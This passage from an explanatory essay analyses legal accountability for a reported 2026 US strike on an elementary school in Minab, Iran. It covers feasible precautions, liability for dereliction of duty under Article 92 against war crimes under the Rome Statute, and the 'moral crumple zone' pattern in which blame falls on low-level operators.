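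This is an interpretation, and Orenstein does not call a fast pace a breach in itself. He lists the time available among the factors that determine what is feasible. If a shortage of time counts even when the commander chose it, a force could reduce its duty to verify by hurrying. It makes more sense to judge feasibility when the commander sets the pace, by asking whether a slower one was possible.

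Militaries reply that the pace may be necessary. Many governments define feasible precautions as those practicable in all the circumstances of the time, including military ones. A force that waits may lose aircraft on the ground or let the enemy fire first, and lawyers who study the strike months later have information and time that the commander lacked. The reply is convincing for a launcher about to fire, but weaker for a building that had stood beside a naval base for years and was hit on the opening day of a war whose date the United States and Israel had chosen. Orenstein stresses that the school was a fixed site, that US forces could observe the area and that unclassified satellite images showed its civilian use. He finds the strike hard to reconcile with the requirement to do everything feasible.

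Surprise could still justify striking many targets on the first day, but it could hardly justify including a fixed site without checking a recent photograph. An institution can also use the standard to excuse itself. GCPEA, a coalition that campaigns against attacks on schools, cites a US-led strike in 2017 that killed dozens of civilians at a school housing displaced people in Mansourah, Syria. A US report said that "all feasible precautions were taken".

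### From a breach to a person

A state can break the law of war without any individual having committed a crime. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike violated international humanitarian law and leaves US accountability to a second article. Orenstein also separates the questions. In his view, attacking a building that is in fact civilian violates the principle of distinction on its face. The United States holds that an attack does not violate that principle if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Under that position, the case depends on how well the target was checked. Failing to take reasonable steps to verify the building would be a separate violation.

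To prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show intent and knowledge, and Orenstein thinks a mistake based on old records falls well short. The United States has not joined the treaty, and he considers Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which punishes dereliction of duty, more realistic. Prosecutors need only show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and was at least negligent in failing to perform it.

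In March 2026, four months before CNN reported the database warnings, Orenstein wrote that he doubted commanders would be liable unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The later reports may not change his view on war crimes, because an officer can't learn that a building is a school from a notice that its record is ten years old, but they do strengthen a case for dereliction. The table applies his analysis to the people in the reported chain of decisions, none of whom has publicly faced charges.

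| Person | Part in the duty to verify | Dereliction under Article 92 | War crime under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who left the record uncorrected | Shared | Possible for a member of the armed forces, if investigators can trace the failure to one person | Unlikely without intent |
| Senior officer who approved the list | Shared | Possible, and easier to prove if the officer saw the warnings | Unlikely without clearer knowledge |
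| Civilian leader who demanded more targets | Arguable, if the demand counts as planning | None, because the code's offence covers only uniformed personnel | Unlikely without intent |

Others deny that Minab was only a mistake. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had committed war crimes. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is also critical. Sarah Yager, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026), says the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", though she does not claim that anyone meant to hit a school.

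Article 92 is the most usable charge, and it is easiest to apply to people low in the chain of command. Investigators can establish that a particular analyst failed to update a record much more easily than they can show that a general's demand for targets was a failure of duty, and the article does not apply to a defense secretary at all. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even with little control over what happened, and so protects the system and its designers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts concentrated on the errors of the operators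 and pilots.

A reviewer who signs for a target after a few seconds could easily become such a crumple zone. Past strikes only partly support Elish. The CIA penalized some managers as well as a mid-level employee after the Belgrade bombing, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Blame can fall on the nearest operator or on no one, and it didn't reach the people who had set the pace in either of these cases.

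Schiff's proposal to name an accountable commander would help, but the commander who signs for a strike may be several ranks below the one who set the quota. An order that sets the number of targets could also state how many reviewers are on duty and how many minutes each file will get. Whoever signed that order would have decided how much checking was possible, and an investigator could start with that person before questioning the analyst.
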